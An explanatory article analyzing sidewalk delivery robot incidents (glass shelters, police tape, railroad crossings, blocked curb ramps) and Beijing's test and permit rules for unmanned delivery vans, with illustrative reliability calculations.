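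A robot can also check for glass by touch. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a drone uses its camera to find surfaces that might be glass, then taps them gently to confirm. Tapping slows the drone, but it works without any echo or reflection. A sidewalk robot with a soft bumper could do something similar if it approached gaps that might be glass slowly enough.

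### When three sensors fail together

Kashani called the West Town crash unusual because when one sensor misses something, the others normally catch it. Whether it was unusual depends on how often the sensors fail for the same reason.

Suppose that each of three sensors misses a glass panel 1 time in 100. (The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any company's robots.) If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss the same panel with probability

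0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from one shared cause, such as very clean glass at a bad angle, that defeats all three together. Engineers write the shared fraction as *β* and the miss rate of one sensor as *p*:

P(all miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³ = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The sensors now fail together on about one panel in a thousand, a thousand times as often as before. Chicago had roughly 100 robots at the time of the crashes. If each passed ten panels a day, the shared cause would make all of a robot's sensors miss the same panel about once a day across the fleet, compared with about once every three years if the sensors failed independently. Most of those misses would do no harm, because a robot normally drives past a panel rather than into it.

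Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness barely helps, because it shrinks the second term, which was already tiny, and leaves the first at one in a thousand. Halving the shared fraction would help far more, since it would halve the total. To find shared causes, a designer should test all the sensors together on the glass that is hardest to detect. Testing each sensor separately on ordinary sidewalks would not reveal these causes.

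A remote operator is not a fully independent safeguard, because the operator watches video from the robot's cameras and will also find it hard to notice glass that the cameras fail to show. Serve's automatic brake has the same limitation because it depends on the sensors to detect the obstacle.

### Adding bus shelters to the list

After the crashes, Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. It also says it has improved how the system interprets glass and is updating its next generation of hardware. Coco told its operators never to drive a robot through a shelter, even if the way looks clear, and gave them more training.

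Both new rules rely on recognizing the shelter, which is easier than detecting its glass. A shelter has posts, a roof and usually a bench, and it stays in one place, so a camera, a map or an operator can identify it even when the panels are invisible. Coco's rule also spares the operator from deciding whether there is glass between the posts, which is the judgment that failed. Serve's rule helps even if the sensors miss the glass again, because a robot at half speed hits with a quarter of the energy and has twice as long to react.

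The rules should prevent many future crashes at bus shelters, provided the robot or operator recognizes the shelter. They don't cover a glass door propped open across the sidewalk, a glass balustrade beside a ramp or a clear windscreen around a café's tables. Serve's work on interpreting glass may help with these, but the slowdown near shelters won't. Coco could write a broader rule against driving between any two posts with a roof over them, but this would also stop robots from passing under construction scaffolding, where the sidewalk often runs.

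Engineers have a reasonable case for learning from incidents this way. If developers can't foresee every situation, as Kumar argues, they have to account for some hazards after deployment. Common hazards tend to turn up early, so the first fixes should prevent a large share of later incidents. A company can also update its whole fleet after one robot's incident, whereas each human courier has to learn the lesson separately.

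There is even a way to estimate how incomplete the list still is. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed in 1953 that the chance of the next event being of a new type is roughly

(number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of events)

If a company has recorded 40 incidents, and 10 of them are each the only one of their type, about a quarter of future incidents will be of types it has not seen before. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, but they rarely do for a growing fleet. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported in December 2026 that Serve has since expanded into three neighborhoods there.

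The case for learning from incidents is weaker for glass than for most hazards. By 2017, researchers had reported that depth cameras miss clear glass, and bus shelters are common on the streets where the robots work. A test with a freshly washed panel could have exposed the problem without breaking anything in public. Learning on the street also puts other people at risk. Josh Robertson, who started a petition to pause Chicago's pilot program, said someone could have been on the other side of the glass, where people wait for the bus.

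Companies also don't automatically learn from each other's crashes. Coco's operator steered a robot into a shelter less than two days after Serve's robot had hit one, and Coco wrote its rule only after its own crash. Serve says it is now sharing what it learned with the city.

### Who sent the robot under the police tape

Better sensors can make glass visible, but they don't solve the problem of police tape, which a camera can usually see easily. On September 13, 2022, police closed off an area outside Hollywood High School in Los Angeles after reports of a shooting that turned out to be a hoax. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Delivery robot goes through crime scene*, video shows a Serve robot pausing at the yellow tape, driving on when a cameraperson lifts it, and passing a group of officers.

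Serve told TechCrunch that a remote operator decided to drive the robot past the police tape (*This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have*, 2022). At the time, the company required an operator to watch and assist its robots at every intersection. An operator also took control whenever a robot could not find a way around an obstacle within 30 seconds. This robot had just finished a delivery and reached an intersection, so an operator took over. The operator stopped at the tape, but went ahead when bystanders raised it and seemed to wave the robot through.

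William Gude, who filmed the scene, told Gizmodo that the robot had kept trying to get around the tape before someone lifted it. That sounds like software searching for a path, but an operator could have produced the same movements, so the video alone doesn't show who was driving. Serve gave a detailed account and blamed its own employee, so its account is probably right, although it also protects the software's reputation.

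Kashani went further and said "the robot did the right thing; it stopped", but by the company's account, the operator stopped it. Kashani also said the robot would never have crossed without a person's approval and that Serve had found it needed to rely more on AI. The incident offers little support for this, because nobody learned what the software would have done once the tape was out of the way.

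A robot whose software treated the tape only as an obstacle might well have driven on. Ordinary collision avoidance requires the robot's path to avoid solid objects. Obeying the tape requires the robot to stay out of the area the police have closed until someone with authority reopens it. When a bystander lifts the tape, nothing solid blocks the path, but the area is still closed.

Police tape matters because of the rule it marks, since the tape is too light to damage a robot and the robot could probably push through it. A robot has to determine which side of the tape is closed, who may lift it, and what to do if police put it up while the robot is already inside, none of which a distance sensor can measure. "Never cross police tape" would be the wrong rule in that last case, because the robot ought to leave.

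The bystanders' wave also suggests a limit to the idea, drawn from the Chinese concrete video, that a robot should heed people who signal to it. A robot can usually obey anyone's signal to stop, because an unnecessary stop on a sidewalk tends to do little harm. It should be much more careful with a signal to go, and at a barrier it should accept one only from a person with the authority to open it.

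A Serve spokesperson told Vice that the company's standard procedure was already to "reroute and not cross barrier tapes". The operator in Hollywood either forgot the rule or thought that the wave overrode it. In Chicago, the video may not have shown Coco's operator the glass at all. More training might have helped Serve's operator, but Coco's operator needed either better information or a rule that didn't depend on seeing the glass.

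Serve said it would train staff and write new rules for what to do when someone waves a robot through a barricade. Kashani also suggested getting live information from the police so that robots could avoid incidents, or having the software recognize officers and remind operators of the law. The police information would cover only reported scenes, however, and an emergency is likely to begin before anyone enters it into a database.

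### Robots that stopped beside the police

In April 2026, two robots that appeared to be Serve's reached another police incident in Hollywood. About half a dozen police officers, firefighters and paramedics were attending to a man who seemed to be in a mental health crisis. The robots stopped facing each other beside the group (Landymore, 2026, *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*). One backed out after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot (30 centimeters) from the group for about three minutes, until the responders wheeled the man away on a stretcher.

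Landymore's account mentions no tape, so the robots may have had no marked boundary to detect. A passerby would have understood from the uniforms and the man's distress that they should keep back. The person filming said that anyone standing that close would be arrested. The robots hit nobody, which is all that collision avoidance requires, but one of them took up space that the responders might have needed. It also carried a camera close to a man in distress, which matters because Serve had given the Los Angeles police footage from one of its robots in 2023, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*.

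It isn't clear whether software or an operator kept the second robot there. The first robot left after half a minute, which matches Serve's 2022 limit for calling an operator, but the match could be a coincidence, and the company may have changed the limit since.

In a similar case in Chandler, Arizona, on June 15, 2026, DoorDash's delivery robot Dot drove into the scene of a police SWAT operation. Officers ordered it to turn around, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), but it did not leave. The police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot, Geo News (2026) reported. DoorDash nonetheless said that Dot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting while the police managed the scene, as Moritz recounts.

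Stopping made sense for a robot that could not interpret the scene, but once officers had told it to leave, staying put was no longer the cautious choice. A robot in that position could back out, as one of the Hollywood robots did, along the path it had just driven, which was clear moments before. It would still need to check behind itself for people and have some way to recognize the order, such as a microphone or an operator who was listening.

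## Robots that stopped on railroad tracks and curb ramps

DoorDash's robot in Chandler got in the way by standing still, but nothing was about to hit it. Stopping doesn't always make a slow robot safe, although people commonly assume it does. It removes the robot's own kinetic energy, but a moving train, bus or car can still hit the robot, and somebody may need the spot where it is standing.

### A train in Miami

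At about 8 p.m. on Thursday, January 15, 2026, Guillermo Dapelo was walking his dogs in Miami when he saw a Coco robot standing on a railroad crossing. He estimated that it had been stuck there for 15 minutes by the time a Brightline passenger train hit it. His video, described in Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026), shows the robot motionless as the train approaches and tears it apart. The crash caused no reported injuries.

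An Uber Eats courier had already phoned Coco to say where the robot was. Dapelo told the news agency Storyful that the train came "within a matter of minutes" of the call, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026), so the courier may have phoned near the end of the 15 minutes. Coco should not have needed the call, because it says that "human safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. Coco did not say in its statement when its staff noticed the problem or what they did.

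Coco executive Carl Hansen attributed the robot's stop on the tracks to "a rare hardware failure". He said the robot was not making a delivery and that Coco's robots had crossed the same tracks several times a day for over a year.

That record is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Coco's robots make a total of ten crossings a day, each taking 11 seconds, and that a robot breaks down once in every 1,000 hours of driving. The robots would then spend about 11 hours a year on the tracks and break down there about once in 90 years. With a breakdown every 100 hours, it would be about once in nine years. Coco may have been unlucky, or its robots may break down more often than that. The crossing itself could also cause breakdowns, since the gap beside each rail can trap a small wheel and the jolts can shake a connector loose.

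One local report seems to describe a second collision, but it was probably the same crash. Knese (2026), in *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks*, places the collision in Fort Lauderdale, about 40 kilometers north of Miami, on a Friday. Knese names no company, street or time, and gives no date beyond the weekday. FOX 7 Austin was among the outlets that covered the Miami crash on Friday the 16th, which could explain the different day. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) covers only the Miami crash on the 15th. So does a letter that Patronis (2026), a Florida congressman, sent to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) 13 days after that crash. He would have had good reason to mention a second collision if one had already happened, but one could have happened in Fort Lauderdale later.

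Patronis asked whether the Miami crash had triggered any duty to report it to the NTSB. Those duties depend mainly on casualties, evacuations and costly damage, so a crash that crushed a robot may not have met the threshold. Two days later, Lassen (2026) wrote in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident* that *Trains* magazine had asked the NTSB whether it was investigating, but had no answer to report. A reader commenting on the article recalled a freight train hitting another delivery robot some years earlier, probably around Oregon State University.

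Hansen said Coco was grateful that the train had hit a robot and not a vehicle. A car on the tracks would have put the passengers in more danger, but a light robot can hurt people without touching them. On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A stalled robot would give a bus driver the same reason to brake as this moving one did. In *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*, Landymore mentions a robotaxi that braked hard but still hit a delivery robot stopped at the end of a crosswalk.

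### What could have kept the robot off the tracks

A train cannot steer around a robot, and it needs a long distance to stop:

stopping distance = v² / (2a)

where *v* is the train's speed and *a* is how quickly it slows. At 27 meters per second (60 miles per hour), a train that loses 1 meter per second every second needs about 360 meters and 27 seconds. By the time the driver can make out a small robot at night, it is probably too late. Whatever prevents the collision has to happen earlier.

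The surest way to keep a robot from stopping on the tracks is to route it around the crossing. Coco would delete every route over the tracks from the set *X* that the planner chooses from. This works for any fault, because the company only has to know that a disabled robot must not end up on a railroad. Trips would be longer, and where there is no bridge or underpass, Coco could not serve the far side of the line.

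A robot that has to cross could first check that it can get clear. If the danger zone is *w* meters wide and the robot is *l* meters long and travels at speed *v*, it should enter only when

(w + l) / v + margin < T

where *T* is the shortest warning that the crossing signals give before a train arrives. Federal rules in the United States require at least 20 seconds. A one-meter robot that crosses a 15-meter zone at 1.5 meters per second needs about 11 seconds, so even if the lights came on just as it entered, it would have 9 seconds to spare.

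The calculation assumes that the robot keeps moving, so a good check would also confirm that the far side has room, the battery has enough charge, and each wheel has been responding normally. Such a check would catch a robot that was already failing, if the designers had thought to test the failing part, but not a part that broke without warning halfway across. Coco has not named the part that failed in Miami, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a check would have helped.

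Backup hardware also requires designers to foresee the fault. A spare battery, for example, doesn't help if a wheel jams. A handle and a brake-release lever would help with nearly any fault, but only if someone is there to use them. Two adults could drag one of Coco's 45-kilogram robots a few meters, but no company should rely on passers-by to risk being hit by a train.

The remaining measure is to phone the railroad. Public crossings in the United States carry a blue sign with the railroad's emergency number and the crossing's ID code. The courier phoned Coco, which could not stop a train. A railroad dispatcher could have warned the driver or held the train, and 15 minutes would probably have been enough. Coco could store the number and code for every crossing on its map and have an operator call whenever a robot stays on the rails for more than a few seconds. This would work equally well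 whether the robot had a dead battery, had a jammed wheel or had been tipped over. It would fail only if the train was already close, so a company using the crossing would still want the entry check.

A vehicle that can still move may be able to drive off the tracks, even through a lowered gate. On November 17, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the gates down reversed through a gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. This damaged the barrier, but no train hit the taxi. Ordinary collision avoidance would have kept the taxi on the tracks, because it treats a lowered gate as an obstacle.

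### A curb ramp in Pittsburgh

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship robot sat motionless on the curb ramp at the far side. In an essay on the website of NCDJ, a center for disability journalism, she writes that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians or move when she reached it. She was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She got out by driving up the curb beside the ramp. Girma (2020) quotes her describing this as a painful jolt that could have left her stuck halfway.

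Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a sidewalk earlier that month, according to a local radio report relayed by The Spoon, a food technology site.

The university paused testing the same day (The Pitt News, *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). Starship reviewed video of the incident and issued an updated statement the next evening, according to Wolfe. The robots were due back that Friday (Martines, *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*). Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* cites a report that tests resumed after Starship changed its software and that the full service opened in January. If the change came before that Friday, it took no more than four days. That would suggest that where the robots waited was a fairly simple setting, and that nobody had questioned it until a robot trapped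 someone.

A curb ramp is an obvious place for a robot to wait because it leads onto the crosswalk. It may also be the only way a wheelchair user can leave the street. Federal accessibility standards allow ramps as narrow as 91 centimeters. A robot half a meter wide in the middle of a ramp that narrow leaves about 20 centimeters on either side, and a power wheelchair needs around 65.

Two years later, researchers interviewed a woman in a wheelchair who had met another company's robot on a crosswalk during a trial in Pittsburgh. She rated it 5 out of 5 for safety and liked that it would stop before reaching her and wait until she had moved (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023, *Sharing the Sidewalk*). Ackerman had met much the same behavior. It works when the person has room to go around the robot. On a narrow ramp, the robot and the wheelchair user can end up waiting for each other, which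 leaves the wheelchair user in traffic.

Girma, who travels with a guide dog, stood in front of a robot to test its response. She hoped it would detect her and roll away, but it stayed put. A robot programmed only to avoid hitting people can do so by staying still. To get out of her way, it would need a separate rule to back up or pull aside when someone cannot get past.

### A sudden stop in West Hollywood

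A stop can also cause a collision directly. On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve robot kept swerving into his path, then braked suddenly, and his scooter hit it. Chaney's phone video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with hateful attacks on him, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

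Chaney also said that the robot then backed into him, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025). Serve replied that the robot had tried to let him go first and then stopped completely, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that Serve denied the robot had reversed, said it had made a fail-safe stop because its software misread where Chaney was going, and promised a council of disabled advisers.

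The dispute over reversing matters for blame, but both sides agree that the robot stopped in front of him. The distance a scooter needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where *t* is the rider's reaction time. At 1.8 meters per second (4 miles per hour), with a one-second reaction and gentle braking of 1.5 meters per second squared, *d* is about 2.9 meters. If a robot cuts in closer than that and stops dead, the rider will hit it even if he reacts normally. Chaney said that he would have fallen if he had been on crutches that day.

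If the summary of Serve's explanation is accurate, a fail-safe stop can happen just when a pedestrian has the least room to avoid the robot. The software's confidence in its prediction of a pedestrian's movement is most likely to drop when the robot and the pedestrian are close together and both changing course. Slowing gradually in a straight line would give a person behind the robot more time, but it would be the wrong response if somebody were in front.

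### The Chicago cluster

Coco robots bunched up on a Chicago sidewalk on Monday, August 31, 2026, judging by the date of ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). Coco apologized and told ABC7 that its team cleared the cluster within minutes and that it had since fixed the routing behavior and added safeguards. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) places the incident in Lincoln Park and describes residents' frustration with sidewalk traffic jams.

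Coco did not explain the "deployment error" further, but good routing could produce a cluster. If several robots leave the same station at the same time and use the same criteria to choose a route, they will all take the same path. When they meet, each one treats the others as obstacles and gives way. They need a rule for which robot goes first, or staggered departures, because they can't settle this with a glance or a gesture as people in a doorway do.

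Each robot in the cluster may have stopped only briefly and for a good reason. A limit on how long one robot may stand still would not have prevented the blockage. Runners and wheelchair users need enough clear sidewalk to pass, and only software that tracks the whole fleet can enforce a minimum clear width.

### How passers-by keep robots moving

Weinberg and colleagues watched the later Pittsburgh trial, which ran from June to December 2021 with robots from Kiwibot. They recorded 25 hours of operation over 16 sessions and interviewed eight pedestrians. At most three robots ran at once. Residents placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot added 1,400 simulated ones to put the robots among people.

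The robots got stuck on pavement cracks, a grass verge, a grate and a vacuum hose a contractor had run across the sidewalk. At the hose, a robot stopped, turned around, came back and tried again until a construction worker lifted the hose. One woman lifted a robot out of a crack and patted it. These robots weighed 15 kilograms, a third as much as Coco's current model. Another woman nudged a robot out of a grate with her foot after it sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". Others didn't help, including a man who posed his dog for a photograph beside a stuck robot.

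The researchers saw no collisions or near misses, which they attributed to quiet routes and the robots' tendency to stop. The trial as a whole had 17 recorded incidents involving outsiders, although the paper itemizes only 15. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. There were also three cases of vandalism, one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer.

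Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss studied people in Tallinn who freed delivery robots from snow, using street observation, their own experiences and online comments (*With a Little Help of Humans*, 2022). Weinberg and colleagues note that some of those comments called the help free labor for delivery companies. Robots did not always get help. Tallinn's police once found a robot stuck in snow at a crosswalk and wrote that no pedestrian had helped it, according to Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*. The robot freed itself just as an officer got out of the car, and the police stopped traffic to let it cross.

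*Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) offers a rough measure of how long help takes. Researchers secretly steered robots that appeared to need help, and in 15.5 hours they counted 29 occasions when passers-by stepped in, 12 by individuals and 17 by groups. That is one every 32 minutes. If help arrives at random at that rate, the chance that someone steps in within 15 minutes is

1 − exp(−15/32) ≈ 37 percent

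The figure would vary widely by street and time of day, and the researchers had designed their robots to attract help. It still suggests that a company cannot rely on passers-by to recover its stopped robots.

Much of the public's help consists of making way for robots, which is less visible than lifting them. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) analyzed how people on the street let delivery robots through and concluded that the robots depend on being "granted passage". *Walking with Robots* (2026) finds the same pattern in studies from Europe, the United States and South Korea, where people clear space for robots that companies present as fully autonomous. Some people cannot make room so easily. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that robots and people with mobility disabilities struggle with similar sidewalk conditions. A robot is therefore likely to get stuck where a wheelchair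 user cannot get around it.

Common safety measures can miss this problem. *Evaluation of sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* used video from Northern Arizona University to measure post-encroachment time, which is the gap between one traveler leaving a spot and another arriving there:

PET = t(second arrives) − t(first leaves)

A short gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it indicates a near miss. A robot parked on a ramp doesn't leave, so there is no gap to measure and the blockage is not counted as a conflict.

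### Why a stop needs a place and a time limit

If the minimal risk condition means only "speed = 0", the Coco robot on the tracks met it for 15 minutes. A more useful condition would be

speed = 0, position in *A*, and time stopped < *L*(position)

Here *A* is the set of places where a robot may stop, and *L* is how long it may stay in each. Listing the permitted places is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a designer will forget some of the forbidden ones. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers following Starship's new fleet in Stockholm saw Christmas tree stalls disrupt the robots' routes. A robot that treated any unfamiliar place as unsuitable for a long stop would keep moving past the stalls if it could, even without a rule about Christmas trees.

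The time limit has to vary because harm builds up at different speeds. Ackerman was in danger within one change of the traffic light, so the limit for a curb ramp should be seconds. At public meetings during the Kiwibot trial, members of Pittsburgh's disability task force objected to a one-hour limit for moving scooters that blocked a sidewalk, and Weinberg and colleagues apply the same objection to robots. On a railroad with a train every 30 minutes, a robot that breaks down at a random moment and stays for 15 minutes has a 50 percent chance of being there when a train comes. Removing it within two minutes lowers the chance to about 7 percent.

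A robot with no power cannot choose where it stops, and it cannot move away when its time is up. The company therefore has to meet the place requirement in advance, by planning routes that spend as little time as possible where a breakdown would be dangerous. Its staff then have to move the robot within the time limit. To reach a stalled robot within 10 minutes on a bicycle at 15 kilometers per hour, someone has to be within 2.5 kilometers of it, so one person can cover at most about 20 square kilometers. A company that promises a short limit has to pay for enough people to meet it.

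Time limits can also push operators into bad decisions. Coco's operator in Chicago might have studied the bus shelter for longer, which an operator under a time limit would be less likely to do. A reasonable compromise is to set short limits only where waiting is dangerous and allow longer stops on wide sidewalks.

Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues found limited legislative guidance on fail-safe behavior in the Stockholm project, although Beijing does penalize delivery vans for stopping in a junction. The robot's movements after the Tallinn bus crash led to a dispute. According to The Machine Record, Starship says its data show that the robot cleared the road and then waited safely at the edge for several minutes. The city's bus company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police arrived. Clearing the road protects other traffic, but the police may need the robot to stay after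 a collision, so a rule to clear the road has to specify how far the robot may go.

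## Beijing's test and permit rules for unmanned delivery vehicles

In 2023, five Beijing city departments issued trial measures for the road testing and commercial operation of unmanned delivery vehicles, *北京市无人配送车道路测试与商业示范管理办法（试行）*. The rules include some of the places where the vehicles must not stop. Annexes set out the product requirements, the tests and the design of the test site. The tests cover 47 scenarios, enough to show what a detailed written list includes and omits.

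### From the laboratory to paid deliveries

On the road, the measures treat a van much like a bicycle. It must keep to the bicycle lane, or to the right side of the road where there is none, and may not exceed 15 kilometers per hour. A company that wants to deliver with such vans goes through five steps:

1. **Product inspection.** A laboratory checks the van's size, brakes, sensors and other equipment.
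2. **Closed-site tests.** The van has to pass every scenario on the list at an approved site.
3. **Application.** The company describes the van's operational design domain and the minimal risk conditions it can reach. It names a responsible driver, who may work remotely, and shows liability insurance of at least 3 million yuan per van. The district then issues a permit for up to 24 months.
4. **Road testing.** Vans of the same model must drive themselves for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers on the roads where the company wants to deliver. They may not make deliveries, break traffic rules or have an accident for which they are mainly responsible.
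5. **Commercial operation.** A second permit, also for up to 24 months, allows deliveries on the tested roads.

The road test filters out only very unsafe vans. If a van causes accidents at random at a rate of *r* per kilometer, its chance of driving 1,000 kilometers without one is

exp(−1,000r)

A van with Shenzhen's reported rate of 0.35 accidents per 10,000 kilometers would have a 97 percent chance of completing Beijing's 1,000-kilometer test without an accident. At ten times that rate, it would still have a 70 percent chance. The ban on traffic violations is probably harder to satisfy, but only if someone notices the violations. A company can also finish quickly, because 1,000 kilometers takes 67 hours at top speed and several vans can share the distance.

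Road testing can still expose a van to unlisted hazards because it takes place on the actual delivery streets, but the van may not meet a rare one. If, hypothetically, a van met wet concrete once every 10,000 kilometers, it would have about a 10 percent chance of meeting any during the test. Even if it did, driving through the concrete might not count as a violation or an accident.

### Records, reports and penalties

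Once a van is on the road, it sends its position, speed and video to a city platform. If it has a collision or other accident, changes control mode or fails, it also has to save a fuller record from 90 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after. The company keeps these records for at least a year.

Thirty seconds of data after the contact would not have been enough when a van dragged a scooter in Xianyang. The recording would have ended almost 50 seconds before another road user saw the van still dragging the scooter, though the live video might fill the gap. Dongguan's draft rules (*东莞市功能型无人车道路测试与商业应用工作管理办法*, 2026) call for at least 30 minutes of data after an event, which is much more useful when the harm continues after the impact.

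A longer record doesn't help if nothing triggers it. A van that drives across freshly poured concrete and keeps going may register no collision, fault or change of control, so it would save no special record of the damage.

Companies' quarterly reports must give the number of disengagements, their causes and their types, such as a system fault, a flaw in the driving strategy or a human takeover. A disengagement usually means that a person or the software noticed a problem, so the reports can also miss problems that neither noticed. A company with attentive remote drivers may therefore report more disengagements than one with less attentive drivers, even if their vans are equally good.

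The measures also slow down software fixes. A company must apply to the district before making a change that could affect how its vans work, and must stop running them in the meantime. This protects the public from hasty updates but gives the company a reason to save up fixes, which leaves known hazards in place for longer.

District officials can suspend vans or withdraw a company's permission over violations and, it appears, over conduct with "adverse effects" (不良影响), a phrase broad enough to cover a ruined concrete slab or harvest. This may be the most useful provision for unlisted hazards, because it can apply whenever people object, even if nobody foresaw the problem. However, officials can use it only after the damage is done, and the measures don't require companies to give residents or builders a number to call.

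### What the test list contains

The test annex, *北京市无人配送车能力评估内容与方法（试行）*, groups its 47 scenarios under 19 headings. Eleven scenarios concern cybersecurity. The other 36 cover driving, faults and human takeover, and most of the driving scenarios involve traffic lights, pedestrians, bicycles or other vehicles. The heading for obstacles has only two scenarios, a lane divider and roadworks.

Each scenario runs once, with an empty van, in daylight, on a dry road and with visibility of at least 500 meters. A single run is weak evidence. If a van handles a scenario correctly with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent runs with probability

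pⁿ

A van that handles a scenario correctly half the time therefore has a 50 percent chance of passing that test. The length of the list partly makes up for this, since a van that is 90 percent reliable in each of the 36 scenarios would pass them all at the first attempt only about 2 percent of the time. However, the company can adjust the van after a failure and try again, and the annex sets no limit on attempts.

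Testers may add random elements to a scenario, which lets them try something the company hasn't prepared for. They don't have to, however, and a testing center that wants to treat all its customers alike may prefer to run the standard version.

### Running three hazards through the tests

Only the roadworks test has much bearing on wet concrete. The tester sets up a construction sign on a straight stretch of road, and the van must stop or go around it. This would catch a van that ignores construction signs, but not one that drives into unmarked wet concrete. A van could also pass by steering around the sign and into wet concrete behind it, because the pass criterion doesn't restrict where the detour may go.

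The measures' definition of the operational design domain covers more conditions than their tests do. Article 39 includes the state of the road surface and temporary changes to the road in that definition. If a company limits its vans to finished pavement, wet concrete is outside the domain, and Article 9 requires the van to be able to reach a minimal risk condition there. But no test checks whether the van can detect that it has left finished pavement.

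*北京市无人配送车封闭测试场技术要求（试行）* requires the test site to have asphalt, cement and gravel surfaces, a railroad crossing with signals, and a stock of cones and water-filled barriers. No test scenario uses the gravel or the railroad crossing, although a van that stalled on a real crossing would be in the same danger as the Coco robot in Miami. A van can safely cross all three surfaces, so a test for wet concrete would need a surface that looks passable but isn't, such as a shallow tray of wet clay.

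The driving tests take place on a dry road, so none of them involves floodwater. Beijing's product requirements do include a water test, in which the van has to keep driving itself normally, with its lights and horn working, in water up to 10 centimeters deep. No test checks whether it stays out of deeper water.

Other cities have chosen different depths. Shenzhen's *功能型无人车基本参数要求* sets 12 centimeters, while Dongguan's draft sets 30. Both specify a ground clearance of 11 to 16 centimeters, so 30 centimeters of water would reach well up the body. For a watertight van of footprint *A* (in square meters) and mass *m* (in kilograms), the water supports this share of the weight:

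1,000 × A × (depth − clearance) / m

The largest van that Beijing allows has a footprint of 3.3 square meters and an empty mass of 750 kilograms. In water 30 centimeters deep, buoyancy would support between 62 and 84 percent of its weight, leaving the tires little grip. A heavier or leakier van would keep more grip. At Shenzhen's 12 centimeters, buoyancy would support at most about 4 percent of the van's weight. A water test that is too deep could therefore encourage a company to build vans that enter water they can barely steer in.

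A fallen scooter is the hazard that Beijing's test list comes closest to covering. In one scenario, the van has to avoid several stationary bicycles or scooters. In a second, it fails if it misses a pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle in its path, misclassifies it or gets its position wrong. Zelos said that its van misjudged the shape and position of the scooter in Xianyang, the kind of mistake the second scenario is meant to detect.

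The annex doesn't require a test with a scooter lying on its side. The test site has to provide a dummy electric scooter, which a tester could lay down in a minute, but the test would catch a problem with fallen scooters only if the tester thought to try it.

None of the scenarios in Beijing's test covers what a delivery van does after it hits something. A collision fails the van and ends the test, so a van could pass every scenario and still drag a scooter for a minute. Article 33 requires companies to stop operating immediately after an accident and call the police, but they can only do so if somebody knows the accident happened.

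### Where a van may and may not stop

A van can fail several of the tests by standing still. It fails if it halts on a crosswalk without reason, stops in the middle of a junction because the light has turned red, or takes more than three seconds to set off at a green light with nothing in the way. The vegetable van that stood at a green light in Xi'an for several minutes would have failed if it had done that during its single test run.

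Under Article 24, a van that breaks down or meets bad weather must slow down, park in a safe place nearby or get help from staff on the spot, depending on the situation. In the software fault test, an engineer shuts down part of the driving software while the van is moving, and the van must detect the fault, brake to a stop and turn on its hazard lights.

These requirements can conflict in a junction, though they are compatible on a straight road, where the fault test takes place. A newer draft standard, described below, requires the van to stop within five seconds of a software fault. At 15 kilometers per hour, it can travel at most 21 meters in that time. If the software fails as the van enters a junction 30 meters across, it cannot clear the junction before it has to stop. The test list doesn't include this combination, and the measures don't specify which duty comes first.

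One reasonable rule would be for the vehicle to leave the junction if its steering, brakes and obstacle detection still work, and to stop at once if they don't. To follow it, a company would have to build a simple backup system that can finish a crossing after the main software has failed.

The measures also rely on the remote driver when a van leaves its domain. The product requirements allow a delay of up to 0.3 seconds for the video that reaches the driver and 0.12 seconds for the command that goes back. If the driver takes one second to react, a fully loaded van at top speed on a dry road needs about

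4.17 × (0.3 + 1 + 0.12) + 2 = 7.9 meters

to stop, where 4.17 is the speed in meters per second and 2 is the permitted braking distance in meters. This is short enough for many hazards that the driver can see coming. It doesn't help with one that looks like ordinary road on video.

In case a van can't move at all, Beijing requires a tow hook on the front of each van and staff who can carry out rescues on the spot. But the measures set no limit on how long the staff may take to arrive.

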